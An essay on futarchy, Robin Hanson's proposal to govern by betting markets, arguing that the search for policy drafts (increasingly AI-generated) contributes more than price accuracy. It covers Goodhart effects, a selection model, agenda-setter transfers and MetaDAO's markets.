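# AI-generated policy proposals as the real optimizer in futarchy

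## How a futarchy decides, and where its proposals come from

Futarchy is a form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets decide which proposed policies become law. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, set it out in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), which he revised in 2007 and published in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2013. The idea grew out of his work on decision markets, which estimate what will happen if someone makes a particular decision. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson dates his first post on these markets to April 1996 and says that trials have begun only in the last few years. No country uses futarchy, but some crypto organisations do.

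The prices in such a market settle only whether a given proposal would raise the measure. Someone must first choose which proposal to write. AI systems can draft and screen very large numbers of policies, so much of the selection may happen before any trader sees a price. Whether that matters depends on how the mechanism works.

Hanson's case for futarchy rests on three assumptions: democracies fail largely because they do not gather information that somebody already has; speculative markets are the best known institution for gathering it; and people can tell, after the fact, a rich and happy nation from a poor and miserable one. To support the second assumption, Hanson notes that betting markets beat major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, and beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. The statistician Andrew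 Gelman, in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), thought the first comparison a little misleading, since a poll is a snapshot and was never meant as a forecast. In both cases the traders were answering questions that somebody else had chosen, so even at face value these records are no evidence that a market can come up with a good policy.

### From the metric to the law

The procedure starts with the welfare metric, M, which is the officially defined and measured outcome that determines how the bets pay out. Elected representatives define it by passing bills. Hanson's simplest version is an average of the square root of GDP over all future years, discounted by a few percent a year. The square root makes an extra billion count for less in a rich year than in a poor one. A fuller version could include lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness. Agencies publish the figures afterwards.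 To make corruption harder, Hanson suggests having several agencies measure the same thing and using the median as the official number. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* he recommends one standard metric for nearly all big choices, with specialised metrics only for decisions too small to affect it.

Next, a proposer submits a policy, and two markets open, an adopt market and a reject market. People trade the same asset in both, and its payout equals M once the agencies have published it. If the proposal becomes law, the exchange cancels every trade in the reject market and returns what both sides put in. Otherwise, it does the same for the adopt market. Trades in the remaining market stand.

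Suppose M runs from 0 to 100 and the asset pays $1 per point. Someone proposes replacing a country's fuel subsidies with a flat payment to every household. The price settles at $63 in the adopt market and $60 in the reject market. Anna thinks M would reach 65 under the plan, so she buys at $63 from Ben, who thinks M would be below 63. If the plan is rejected, Anna gets her $63 back, so she only has to estimate how high M would be if the plan were adopted. This is why people can read the adopt price as a forecast of M given adoption. If the plan becomes law and M comes out at 66, Anna gains $3 and Ben loses $3. If M comes out at 58, she loses $5. Once the plan is law, she can also sell the asset instead of waiting for the final figure.

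The price doesn't depend on the chance of adoption, which is easier to see in Hanson's second version, where the assets themselves are conditional. Suppose traders give the plan a 30% chance of passing. A claim that pays M dollars if the plan passes, and nothing otherwise, is worth 0.3 × 63 = $18.90. A claim that pays $1 if the plan passes, and nothing otherwise, is worth $0.30. One of the first claims therefore trades for 63 of the second, and the rate would be the same if the chance of adoption were 5% or 90%. In Hanson's notation, the two forecasts are E[W|N], expected welfare given the new policy N, and E[W|Q], expected welfare given the status quo Q.

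The market estimate, P, is the adopt price minus the reject price, here 63 − 60 = 3 points. It is the gain in the metric that traders expect from the proposal. Under Hanson's basic rule, a proposal becomes law when a market "clearly" estimates that it would raise expected welfare. "Clearly" means that the adopt price must exceed the reject price by a set amount, the adoption margin. The subsidy plan passes with a margin of 2 points but fails with a margin of 4, even though traders expect it to help. As an illustration, Hanson suggests a gap of at least twice the bid-ask spread (the difference between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell), averaged over each of two consecutive weeks.

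A proposal can still be vetoed through another market, where traders bet on welfare as the representatives will define it later, say in a year. If that market clearly forecasts a loss, the proposal is rejected. The veto guards against bugs in the current definition of welfare, because a trader who spots one can bet that the representatives will fix it.

Nobody ever learns whether P was right. Once the subsidy plan is law, the agencies can report that M reached 66, but no one can observe what M would have been without the plan, and the trades that forecast 60 are void. Anna made money by being right about the level of M with the plan in place, but the rule of government uses the difference between M with the plan and M without it.

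### Two gaps between a price and a good policy

What people actually value, including whatever the metric leaves out or mismeasures, is true welfare, V. Traders cannot bet on V, because nobody can write a contract that pays out on it. So P stands in for a proposal's effect on M, and the effect on M stands in for its effect on V. Either substitution can go wrong. If V could go on the same scale as M, the relation would be:

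change in V = P + (change in M − P) + (change in V − change in M)

Suppose the subsidy plan has a P of 3, but it actually raises M by only 1 point and lowers V by 2 because it ruins something the metric does not count. Then −2 = 3 + (1 − 3) + (−2 − 1). The plan still passes because the rule uses only the first term, P.

The middle term, M against P, covers everything traders can get wrong about the metric. Some of these errors are noise in markets with few participants, and others arise because a policy's effects can take decades to appear. *Issues with Futarchy*, an essay written during an internship at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a policy that raises welfare for twenty years and then wrecks it for a century. A trader who spots a 10% mispricing will correct it if the bet resolves in a year. If the bet takes twenty years to resolve, the same 10% comes to about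 half a percent a year, and the trader can earn more elsewhere.

A subtler problem would remain even if traders were clever and patient. A conditional price reflects everything correlated with adoption, including things that adoption does not cause. In Hanson's example, a company board that knows more than the traders is deciding whether to keep or dump its chief executive. Keeping her is a sign that she is doing well, so the price conditional on keeping her can be higher even when the traders' own information suggests that the company would be better off without her. His remedy is to let the insiders trade, or to let the prices make the decision directly, and in either case to set a short window for the decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, disputes that direct control is enough. If news about a proposal can arrive while the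 market is open, the proposal is more likely to pass when the news is good, so the adopt price disproportionately reflects good news, and a proposer who knows this can exploit it.

The last term, the gap between V and M, is the more familiar worry. *Issues with Futarchy* states Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A Goodhart effect is the divergence of a measure from what it stands for when people make choices in order to raise the measure. It can open up either gap, since someone can aim at a high P without a matching gain in M, or at a high M without a matching gain in V. The essay gives an example it calls a caricature, a law that requires everyone to spend an hour a day handing each other $100 bills, on the theory that each transfer adds $100 to GDP. GDP excludes gifts, so the law would have to make people pay each other for some trivial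 service, but the point still holds. The essay also gives a less silly example, in which colleges care only about their place in an official ranking. They would pay people to apply, to look selective, and hire random people to teach one small class each. A committee could keep replacing the criteria with ones that are harder to game, but the essay predicts that the colleges would then maximise those at the expense of whatever they left out. For instance, they might close every department except engineering and computer science to raise graduates' earnings.

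Hanson lists this difficulty among thirty-three objections to his own design, under the heading "Decisions Would Magnify Measurement Errors". He writes that speculators under futarchy should raise measured welfare as much as possible, which they can do by raising real welfare or by raising the amount by which the measure overstates it. The more easily policies can push that error in one direction, the more harm a crude measure might do. Hanson replies that businesses have long faced the same problem when they set incentives for a plant manager or a salesperson, and that it often seems manageable. He adds that anyone who lets crude welfare figures influence policy runs the same risk, with or without a market.

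The second reply is partly right, since a finance minister who steers by GDP can also be misled by it. But a minister can refuse to sign something absurd, and futarchy's basic rule offers few opportunities for such a refusal. Courts may strike down a proposal that violates constitutional rights or substantially alters how the agencies measure welfare, but a law about paid trivial services might do neither. The veto market is probably the better safeguard, since traders would expect the representatives to fix such an obvious flaw within the year. It works only if somebody notices the flaw and the representatives agree that it is one.

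### Who writes the proposals

Hanson builds up to national government through two smaller scenarios, each with a fixed set of options. In the first, a company's markets compare keeping the chief executive with dumping her. In the second, a central bank's markets compare raising interest rates by one unit, lowering them by one unit, and leaving them alone. Everyone already knows these options, so nobody has to ask where they come from. At the national level, any policy that anyone can write down is a candidate, and Hanson says only that candidates would come through "some official process for proposing new policies", perhaps with a fee.

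None of the thirty-three objections is about the source of proposals, though one is about the attention that too many proposals would take up. Hanson raises the question of who may propose under a different heading, on what it means for a market to estimate something "clearly". It is one of several "detail questions" there, along with whether to tax trades and what kind of cash people should bet. His answer to most of them is that a country should start with very conservative rules and let speculators approve looser ones if they expect the looser ones to raise welfare. This seems a good answer for something like the length of a trading window. For the source of proposals it is partly circular, because speculators can approve a new rule about proposing only after somebody has proposed it under the old rule.

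Soon after Hanson handed him the paper at a lunch, Gelman saw a problem with choosing which policies get a market. He wrote in *Questions about Futarchy* that there could be thousands or millions of policies, and he did not see how anyone would decide among them. A fee of the size Hanson had suggested would shut out a lot of people. Gelman wondered whether the system would need something like primary elections, or the satellite tournaments that feed players into a larger event, to narrow the field. He also asked what happens when several conflicting proposals all look better than the status quo, which he expected to be a bigger problem with thousands of proposals.

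Hanson replied in the comments, mostly to the second question. He wrote that the simplest approach is to implement the first proposal that reaches the threshold, after which speculators can consider related proposals or cancel the first one. He also mentioned combinatorial markets, in which traders express opinions about whole packages of proposals. He referred back to the conservative starting rules for the first question. Another reader suggested petitions, with a policy being considered once it had a minimum number of signatures.

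Neither of them pointed out that, under the first-past-the-threshold approach, a proposal competes with the status quo and only indirectly with other proposals. If the subsidy plan has a P of 3 and reaches the threshold first, it becomes law even if someone has an unsubmitted draft that would have scored 9. Traders who know of the better draft can try to bring it forward later, but trading can't produce a draft that nobody has written.

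### MetaDAO

Organisations that use futarchy today are small. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, an investment firm's report from October 2026, counts $50.5 million controlled by decision markets across 22 DAOs. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, keeps its rules and treasury in programs on a blockchain, and its members hold tokens that work a little like shares. MetaDAO, one of these DAOs, launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023 and also sells its decision markets to other projects. MetaDAO's markets have decided 96 proposals for 14 organisations, according to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO*, a directory entry that draws on the organisation's documentation.

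MetaDAO's metric is the price of the organisation's own token, so it needs no legislature or statistics agency. Anyone may write a proposal, but it goes live only after holders have staked enough tokens on it, and only one can be live at a time. People then trade the token for three days in a pass market and a fail market, and trades in the market for the outcome that does not happen are reversed. The program compares the two markets' average prices over those three days. It limits how far the average can move at each update, so a spike in the last minute has little effect on the result.

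The adoption margin depends on who makes the proposal. A proposal from outside the project's team passes only if the token trades at least 3% higher in the pass market than in the fail market, while a team proposal passes unless the token trades more than 3% lower. If the token trades at $1.00 in the fail market, an outside proposal needs a pass-market price of at least $1.03, but a team proposal can pass at $0.98. The markets can therefore adopt a team proposal that traders expect to do mild damage. According to Solana Compass, MetaDAO is still adjusting these settings, and each project can choose its own.

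Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* states that futarchy governs all of MetaDAO's decisions. In one of them, the markets approved a proposal to take on Hanson as an adviser for 0.1% of the token supply over two years. According to the directory entry, however, the team can still overrule the markets in extreme cases while the system is in beta.

A token price is a far narrower metric than Hanson's GDP+. For a holder who wants only a more valuable token, V and M are close. Other people affected by the decisions, such as users of the software, count only to the extent that they move the price. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* notes that, in general, whether an outcome is socially good depends on the objective the market encodes. It adds that these markets seem useful only for decisions big enough to move the price, which would exclude a change of mascot, for example.

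*DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (Ballandies, Carpentras and Pournaras, 2024) reports that in MetaDAO's early days so few proposals came through, and decisions were so hard to reach, that the organisation temporarily appointed two "benevolent dictators" to act on its behalf. The paper rates MetaDAO's market mechanism highly and its process for working out options much lower. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) raises a similar concern, that a handful of parties might determine the exact shape of a futarchy decision, and the values embedded in it, even if members approve the arrangement in a routine vote.

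Ballandies and colleagues also mention that DAOs in general, most of which vote by token and run no markets, approve a high share of proposals. They write that this may be because people tend to present only what they already believe will pass. If so, much of the selection happens before the vote.

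## The argument that search, not price, does the optimizing

In a futarchy, what happens before the market opens limits what the market can achieve. Traders price a proposal, which then passes or fails, and if several proposals are open at once, the prices also rank them. But trading doesn't create policies. Someone selects the proposals from a pool of drafts, including some that are never submitted, and the resulting law can't be better than the best draft in that pool or stranger than the strangest.

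This gives some weight to a condition in *Issues with Futarchy*, which says that the law about handing each other $100 bills would pass "if proposed". That flaw in GDP does no harm as long as nobody thinks of such a law, or everyone who does is too embarrassed to submit it. But someone who systematically searched every kind of law that might raise GDP would probably find it fairly soon.

Markets improve over time because the pool of traders improves. In an introduction to futarchy on its blog, the blockchain project Ethereum (2014) argues that the market is under "evolutionary pressure" to get better, because people who predict badly lose money. Hanson, in *Futarchy*, writes that people who don't realise they lack expertise eventually lose their money, "and then shut up". This should make the forecasts more accurate, but if an accurate market rejects a bad policy, the status quo stays until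 someone writes a better one.

The market can do only a small part of narrowing down the possible proposals. Suppose someone writes 10,000 drafts, scores each by forecasting the market's response to it, and submits only the highest scorer. This private screening is equivalent to halving the number of drafts just over thirteen times. The market then accepts or rejects the submitted draft, which adds at most one more halving.

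### Ten drafts or ten thousand

Hanson offers no formal model of futarchy, but a simple one shows how much search and accurate prices each contribute. Suppose there are n drafts, all aimed at the same problem, and only one can become law. Their effects on the metric M are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, and the average draft leaves M unchanged. The draft with the highest market estimate becomes law. Then:

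expected gain in M = r × m(n) × σ

Here r is the correlation between the market estimate and the actual effect on M, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the winning draft's estimate is m(n) standard deviations above the average estimate. Because the estimates are imperfect, its actual effect is only r × m(n) standard deviations above the average effect. Multiplying by σ converts this into points of M.

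Heights illustrate how m(n) grows. If men average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of ten will be about 186 cm, the tallest of 10,000 about 202 cm, and the tallest of a million about 209 cm. The maximum keeps rising, but each extra centimetre takes far more men than the last.

The table gives the expected gain in units of σ. The column for perfect prices is also m(n) itself.

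| Drafts (n) | r = 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 1.93 | 0.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 2.43 | 0.97 |

With ten drafts, raising r from 0.8 to 1 (perfect prices) increases the gain from 1.23σ to 1.54σ. Keeping prices perfect and going from ten drafts to 10,000 increases it to 3.85σ, an improvement over seven times as large. This comparison is the strongest case for the claim that most of the gain comes from search.

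The right-hand column supports the opposite conclusion. With r at 0.2, 10,000 drafts gain only 0.77σ, the same as ten drafts with r at 0.5. Even a million drafts with the poor market gain less than ten with a good one.

Prices also protect against bad pools of drafts, which search alone does not. Most ideas for new laws would probably do harm, so suppose that the average draft lowers M by 2σ. Even with perfect prices, the best of ten drafts would then lower M by 0.46σ on average, while the best of 100 would raise it by 0.51σ. With r at 0.2, the draft that looked best out of 10,000 would still lower M by 1.23σ on average. Traders who account for how little they know would price that draft as a loss, and it would be rejected.

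### When one draft wins and when many do

The formula assumes that someone picks the best of n drafts, which doesn't happen under Hanson's first-past-the-threshold approach. But the result is much the same if later drafts can replace earlier ones. With perfect prices, a new draft replaces the current law whenever it is better by more than the adoption margin, so once traders have priced the whole pool, the law in force is within one margin of the best draft. The process could be disruptive, since with 10,000 drafts in random order and no margin, the law would change about nine times.

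Other designs are closer to the formula. In *Futarchy and the Transfer Problem*, the winner of an auction submits a bill, others pay a set fee to propose variations, and the markets then pick one version or reject them all. *Futarchy using a sealed-bid auction to avoid liquidity problems* would have the public submit proposals to a company once a month. This would also gather drafts into a visible pool.

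The same calculation applies to private screening, with r as the correlation between the proposer's forecast and the effect on M. If the forecast has a correlation of 0.7 with the market estimate, the market estimate has a correlation of 0.8 with the effect on M, and the forecast contains no other information about M, then r is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Screening 10,000 drafts would then gain about 2.16σ, still more than a perfect market would gain from ten drafts.

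The formula understates the gain from search when proposals don't conflict. A country can adopt both a better fuel policy and a better school policy, so every proposal that clears the margin can become law. Under the same assumptions about the pool and with no margin, each draft adds about 0.4 × r × σ on average, so a thousand times as many drafts would add a thousand times as much. Real policies overlap and compete for the same budget, so gains can't keep growing in proportion to the number of drafts for long, but they could matter a lot in the early years.

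### How accurate the prices might be

Much of this depends on r, and the evidence that r is high is indirect. Besides the election and printer-sales results, Hanson cites racetrack odds that improve on experts' predictions and orange juice futures that improve on government weather forecasts. In laboratory experiments, markets with four traders trading $4 over four minutes have pooled information well. In other experiments he cites, the traders' information was too complex for the few assets on offer, so nobody had a direct incentive to reveal what they knew.

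All of these markets forecast an event or quantity that someone could check later, but nobody can check P. A market could forecast M to within 2 points every time and still be nearly useless for judging a policy that changes M by half a point.

Conditional prices also reflect correlations that adoption doesn't cause, as with Hanson's chief executive, and this could keep r low. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that decision markets reward traders for exploiting these correlations. For example, a costly monument might pass because its adoption would suggest that other traders have good news about the economy. According to the essay, this can happen even if every trader is fully rational. It also argues that the bias is worst when individual estimates are noisy and dispersed, which is when a market should be most useful.

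In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that he has discussed this kind of problem since 1999 and that it has remedies, such as using prices conditional on random decisions. If a policy is adopted by lottery, its adoption gives no information about the economy. In *Futarchy Details*, he suggests deciding at random perhaps 1% of the time, and admits that this has a real drawback because random decisions are far from optimal. The drawback would grow with the number of proposals. If each of 10,000 submitted proposals had a 1% chance of random adoption, about 100 would become law by lottery, and few of those would merit adoption.

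### Prices also guide the search

The argument so far assumes that drafts arrive by chance, which understates what markets contribute. Proposers can see which proposals passed and at what prices, and write more like them. They may also have money at stake. Hanson would auction regular slots for proposals and pay the proposer of an approved one a fraction of its estimated value, maybe a third. Suppose each point of M is worth $1 million to an organisation. At a third, a proposal with a P of 3 would earn its proposer $1 million and one with a P of 9 would earn $3 million, so it would be worth spending up to $2 million more to find the better one. Hanson would start with a lower fraction and raise it gradually, to avoid overpaying for obvious ideas.

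The form of the reward matters as much as its size. Hanson's original paper gives the example of a $100,000 fee for each proposal, repaid tenfold if the proposal passes. Under that rule, a proposal that barely clears the margin earns as much as a much better one, so proposers have little reason to keep searching once they have one that will pass. Paying them a share of the estimated value gives them a reason to continue, but it rewards a high P, and proposers may have other aims.

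*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general version of this point. They argue that a market's payoff rule is the reward AI agents learn from, and that a market can influence which forecasts are worth producing. In their simulation, agents traded contracts about the release of datasets, and a sponsor paid a monitor to supply evidence. When the sponsor paid for each report instead of for new evidence, the record filled with repeats, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. The simulation did not involve futarchy or policy proposals, but it's reasonable to expect drafters to respond to payment similarly.

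Traders can also write proposals themselves. Suppose an ordinary claim on M, one that pays out regardless of which proposals pass, trades at $60. A trader has a draft that she thinks would raise M to 69. She can buy 1,000 claims before submitting it, and if it becomes law and the price rises to $69, she makes about $9,000. In a large market, such profits could pay for a lot of drafting.

Traders can take account of drafts nobody has written yet. Hanson points out that the gap between a proposal's adopt and reject prices may be small if traders expect the proposal to pass soon even if it fails now. For the same reason, the reject price should rise if traders expect a better plan next month and think today's plan would interfere with it.

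I think these points show that the market does more than react. They don't make it a source of policies, because a price is a single number. If the subsidy plan fails, its author learns that traders expected little from it, but not which clause put them off. To address this, a commenter on *Questions about Futarchy* suggested splitting a failed bill into parts, so that traders could predict whether the bill would do better without a certain section. Someone would still have to choose the parts and write the replacement.

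### Better drafts instead of more drafts

Because m(n) grows slowly, adding drafts soon becomes a poor way to improve the outcome. Even with perfect prices, going from 10,000 drafts to a million adds only about 1σ. A drafter who improves the average draft by 1σ achieves the same gain without extra drafts, and that gain doesn't depend on the market's accuracy, since r multiplies only the gain from selection.

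A more varied pool of drafts also increases the gain. If drafters take bigger risks and the spread of the pool rises by half, the best of 100 drafts gains 3.76σ, where σ is the original spread. That is almost as much as the best of 10,000 drafts from the original pool. Near-copies add much less. Suppose someone produces a million variants of the fuel subsidy plan, and the effects of any two have a correlation of 0.9 because they mostly succeed or fail for the same reasons. With perfect prices, the best of the million gains 1.54σ, the same as the best of ten independent drafts.

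A larger spread can also make the market more accurate. Hanson notes that most decisions are too small to have a detectable effect on national welfare, and suggests that someone could propose a general policy for all stadium decisions instead of a single stadium. Suppose that random price noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the effects of stadium proposals have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, r is about 0.2, and the best-looking of 100 drafts gains about 0.05 points. If the effects of general policies have a standard deviation of 1 point, which is ten times larger, r is about 0.9 and the gain is about 2.2 points, which is about 45 times larger.

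m(n) grows slowly partly because we assumed a normal distribution, in which extremely good drafts are extremely rare. If the effects follow an exponential distribution with the same average and standard deviation, the best of ten drafts gains 1.93σ and the best of 10,000 gains 8.79σ. Nobody knows which distribution better describes policies. If a few ideas are enormously better than the rest, generating more drafts helps more than the table shows.

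### How far "mainly" holds

The effects of search and accurate prices multiply, so how much each one adds depends on which improves first. Suppose a futarchy goes from ten drafts and an r of 0.2 to 10,000 drafts and perfect prices, which raises its expected gain from 0.31σ to 3.85σ. If the number of drafts increases first, the extra drafts add 0.46σ and the better prices add 3.08σ. In the reverse order, the prices add 1.23σ and the drafts 2.31σ. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in their simulation, where better information added 0.09 to their measure of market performance when it was improved first and 0.33 when it was improved last.

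Whether a particular futarchy would gain more from search or from better forecasting depends on how many drafts it already has and how accurate its prices are. Going from ten drafts to 10,000 multiplies the expected gain by 2.5 at any level of accuracy r, while making the prices perfect multiplies it by 1/r. More search therefore helps more than any possible improvement in forecasting if r is above 0.4. MetaDAO may have been in that position in its early days, when it had very few proposals. For a futarchy that already has 10,000 drafts and could have a million, the threshold is about 0.8, so better forecasting is more likely to offer the larger gain.

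A commenter on *Issues with Futarchy* at the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, suggested letting some other process, such as an elected legislature, determine which proposals reach the markets. The commenter compared this to a dial, with a more demanding process leaving the markets less scope to choose. They thought it would provide a sanity check and avoid many cases of Goodhart's law. In the formula, if a legislature let through ten of 10,000 drafts at random, the gain with perfect prices would fall from 3.85σ to 1.54σ. A legislature with good judgement would choose better drafts than a random selection, and could reject absurd ones that score well on the metric. But at the most demanding setting, it would send the market a single bill and do nearly all of the selecting itself.

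It is therefore fair to say that search "mainly" does the optimizing when the pool starts small, the drafts differ in substance, and the market is at least moderately accurate. The claim is wrong for a market with an r of 0.2, where most of the effort put into extra drafts would be wasted. Even where the claim holds, it describes gains in the metric and doesn't establish how much of them would be gains in true welfare.

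## What proposers maximize

What proposers want partly determines how much of a gain in the metric is also a gain in true welfare. Some want a high market estimate. A drafter who earns a share of P does best by finding the draft with the highest P, and a trader who buys claims on M before submitting her plan has roughly the same incentive. Other proposers want something for themselves, such as a contract or an exemption from a rule. They look for the draft that brings them the largest private benefit, B, among all those whose P reaches the adoption margin.

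The plan to replace fuel subsidies with a payment to every household has a P of 3. Suppose the margin is 2. Someone who earns a share of P would keep revising the plan to try to raise P to 4 or 5. A company that issues prepaid cards would instead add a clause that sends every payment through its cards. If the card fees lower P to 2, the plan still passes, and the company gains nothing from a higher P.

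### A budget that voters can take or leave

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a proposer in much the same position as the card company. A public body such as a school board proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level already set by law. The body, called the agenda setter, knows what voters want and tries to get the largest budget it can.

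Suppose spending is now 20 and will stay there if the proposal fails. The median voter's ideal is 60, and she dislikes overspending as much as underspending. To her, 100 is as bad as 20, since both are 40 away from her ideal. She will therefore accept 99, as will everyone who wants more spending than she does, so the proposal wins a majority. The setter gets almost 100 because nobody else can make an offer, whereas two candidates competing for her vote would both have offered 60.

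The worse the status quo, the more the setter can get. With the same voter, a fallback of 40 allows almost 80, and a fallback of zero allows almost 120. Voters can therefore be better off if the setter may spend some money without asking them, a result Romer and Rosenthal call paradoxical. If the school board could spend 50 without a vote, it could get at most about 70 from a referendum, instead of 120.

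They also give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on how bad the old one is, but the amount of spending voters will approve does. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

### The same offer in a futarchy

Suppose someone finds a reform that would raise M by 10 points, and the adoption margin is 1. She can attach a transfer to herself that lowers M by up to 9 points, and the bundle will still pass with a P of 1. The traders are right that the bundle is better for the metric than the status quo. But if she takes the full 9 points, M rises by 1 point instead of 10.

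As in the referendum, a bad status quo helps the proposer. If the current law is so harmful that fixing it is worth 20 points, the proposer can attach a transfer that does 19 points of harm. Raising the margin to 4 would limit the harm from the transfer on the 10-point reform to 6 points, but the market would then also reject every reform worth less than 4 points, even one with no transfer attached.

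A transfer can be much larger than the drop it causes in the metric. In *Futarchy and the Transfer Problem*, Hanson imagines a group that finds a way to raise a society's total value from 100 to 105. The group can also take 4 for itself while everyone else loses 5, which lowers the total by 1, and it can do this repeatedly. If it bundles four such transfers with the improvement, the transfers give it 16 and take 20 from the others, but the total still rises from 100 to 101. At that rate, the 9 points of slack on the 10-point reform would allow a transfer of 36 points.

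If most people lost from this bundle, they would vote it down in a referendum. Romer and Rosenthal's setter needs at least half the voters to prefer the offer to the status quo, but a proposer in a futarchy needs only a higher total. The prospect of such a transfer can also encourage wasteful searching. Hanson calculates that the group would be willing to spend at least 15 to find the improvement, which would leave society 14 worse off overall.

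A metric that depends on who gets what would limit some of these transfers. Hanson suggests one definition of national welfare that adds up the square roots of the GDP of various subgroups, which might differ in region, age or income. Suppose two subgroups each have a GDP of 50 and share the improvement of 5 equally, and one of them makes the proposal. With no adoption margin, a bundle with three transfers would still pass, but a fourth would push measured welfare below its starting level. However, if the proposer is a company whose gains and losses fall equally on both subgroups, all four transfers pass, because the metric includes only subgroup totals.

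### When rivals compete the transfer away

Romer and Rosenthal attribute the setter's power to "barriers to entry" in formulating alternatives. They leave open whether competition for the setter's position would bring spending back to the median voter's ideal or let the setter keep some of that power.

Competition works well if a futarchy prices several versions of a proposal together and adopts the best. When someone submits the 10-point reform with a transfer that lowers P by 9, a rival can submit the same reform with a transfer that lowers P by 8, so its P is 2 instead of 1. Another rival can undercut that with 7, and so on until little of the transfer is left. This requires that rivals can copy the reform and submit their versions cheaply, and that they don't agree to share the proceeds.

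Rivals have much less effect under Hanson's first-past-the-threshold approach, which compares each proposal only with the status quo. Versions with transfers costing 9 and 5 both clear the margin, so the worse one becomes law if it does so first. On MetaDAO, which takes one proposal at a time, traders never price two versions side by side.

A commenter on *Futarchy and the Transfer Problem* asks why nobody would propose repealing the transfer straight afterwards, since removing a transfer that lowers M by 9 points should raise M by 9 and so pass easily. Some transfers are hard to undo, for instance because the money is gone or a contract entitles the recipient to compensation. The person who proposes the repeal may also want something for herself. She can combine the repeal with a new transfer that lowers M by 8 points, which leaves M only 2 points above where it began. If every later proposer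 does the same, M will take ten laws to rise by the full 10 points.

The prospect of a better version can limit the transfer even before anyone submits one. Suppose traders see a 50% chance that, if the bundle fails, the reform will soon pass without the transfer. The reject price then rises by 5 points, so the bundle passes only if the transfer reduces its benefit by 4 points or less. If traders put the chance at 90%, no bundle with a transfer can pass. This assumes that the bundle would stay in force once passed.

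AI drafting should strengthen competition between proposals, because once a proposer has published her text, anyone can use a language model to produce a copy without the clause that benefits her. But people may stop looking for reforms if others can remove whatever they hoped to gain, which is one reason Hanson would pay successful proposers a share of their proposals' estimated value.

Hanson's remedy for bundled transfers is the amendment period, which lets the market compare versions of a bill with different transfers. If independent analysts could reliably write a version with no added transfers, he would simply offer it as a third option alongside the original and the status quo. Another commenter objects that in real legislatures, special interests often use amendments to get their provisions into a bill. This is less of a worry when the market adopts the version with the highest estimate,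 because a harmful amendment lowers the estimate unless the harm is too small to affect the price.

The problem mostly disappears when the people who might benefit don't write the options. Hanson mentions using futarchy only to veto a chief executive's big decisions, or to reconsider a standard list of choices at regular intervals.

### 60% of an organisation for $1

In all these cases, the transfer lowers the metric somewhat, and a useful reform makes up for the loss. A transfer that doesn't lower the metric needs hardly any reform alongside it to be approved. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson describes an organisation whose metric is the capital that people invest in it over the next twenty years. People have invested $100 so far, and someone offers to invest $1 more in exchange for 60% of the ownership. If the deal doesn't affect other investments, it raises the metric by $1, so traders should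 approve it.

If the organisation is worth what people have put into it, the newcomer pays $1 for a stake worth $60.60, and the existing owners' stake falls from $100 to $40.40. This loss doesn't affect the metric, which measures capital regardless of who owns it. An adoption margin of $2 would block the offer, but the newcomer could then offer $3.

Hanson writes that redistribution is the hardest issue he knows of and he is still not sure what to do about it. Traders might reject the deal if they expected many more like it, since few people would invest in an organisation without knowing who would end up owning it. Hanson doesn't have much confidence that traders would reject it, or that a better metric would solve the problem.

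A better metric helps, though. MetaDAO uses its token price as the metric, so giving new investors cheap tokens hurts it. In October 2025, traders in its markets evaluated a proposal to sell $6 million of new tokens to two venture capital firms at roughly 30% below the market price, which would have diluted existing holders by 7–8%. The proposal failed and the token price jumped more than 16%, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. A co-founder of MetaDAO said experience had repeatedly shown that investors must pay a premium to get such a deal approved.

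This was an easy case because the discount was visible and the metric measured exactly what holders stood to lose. One of the investors later suggested that the team set price limits in future and settle the terms privately. The market would then approve a range, and the negotiators could agree on whatever terms within it suited them. MetaDAO's lenient margin for team proposals also allows transfers, since the team could take up to 3% of the token's value without offering any improvement.

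Even when a deal benefits holders, the market doesn't show whether they could have got a better one. In June 2026, holders of the token ZKFG used MetaDAO's markets to approve an offer to buy them out and take the project private. Solana Compass reports that the token closed at $0.1614 in the pass market, about 4.5% above its close of $0.1545 in the fail market. These prices suggest that traders preferred the offer to no offer, but the buyers may have been willing to pay more.

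Real organisations limit redistribution through laws and social norms, though some still happens, and Hanson thinks a futarchy could rely on them too. He suggests commitment as a more principled limit. If approved proposals can restrict later ones, an organisation could adopt an early rule that prohibits certain kinds of redistribution. It could have two levels of rules, as many countries do with constitutions and ordinary laws. Changes at the deeper level would be rarer and harder to approve, and would constrain everything above. Alternatively, it could have a single level where any approved proposal can bind future ones. Hanson isn't sure which is better.

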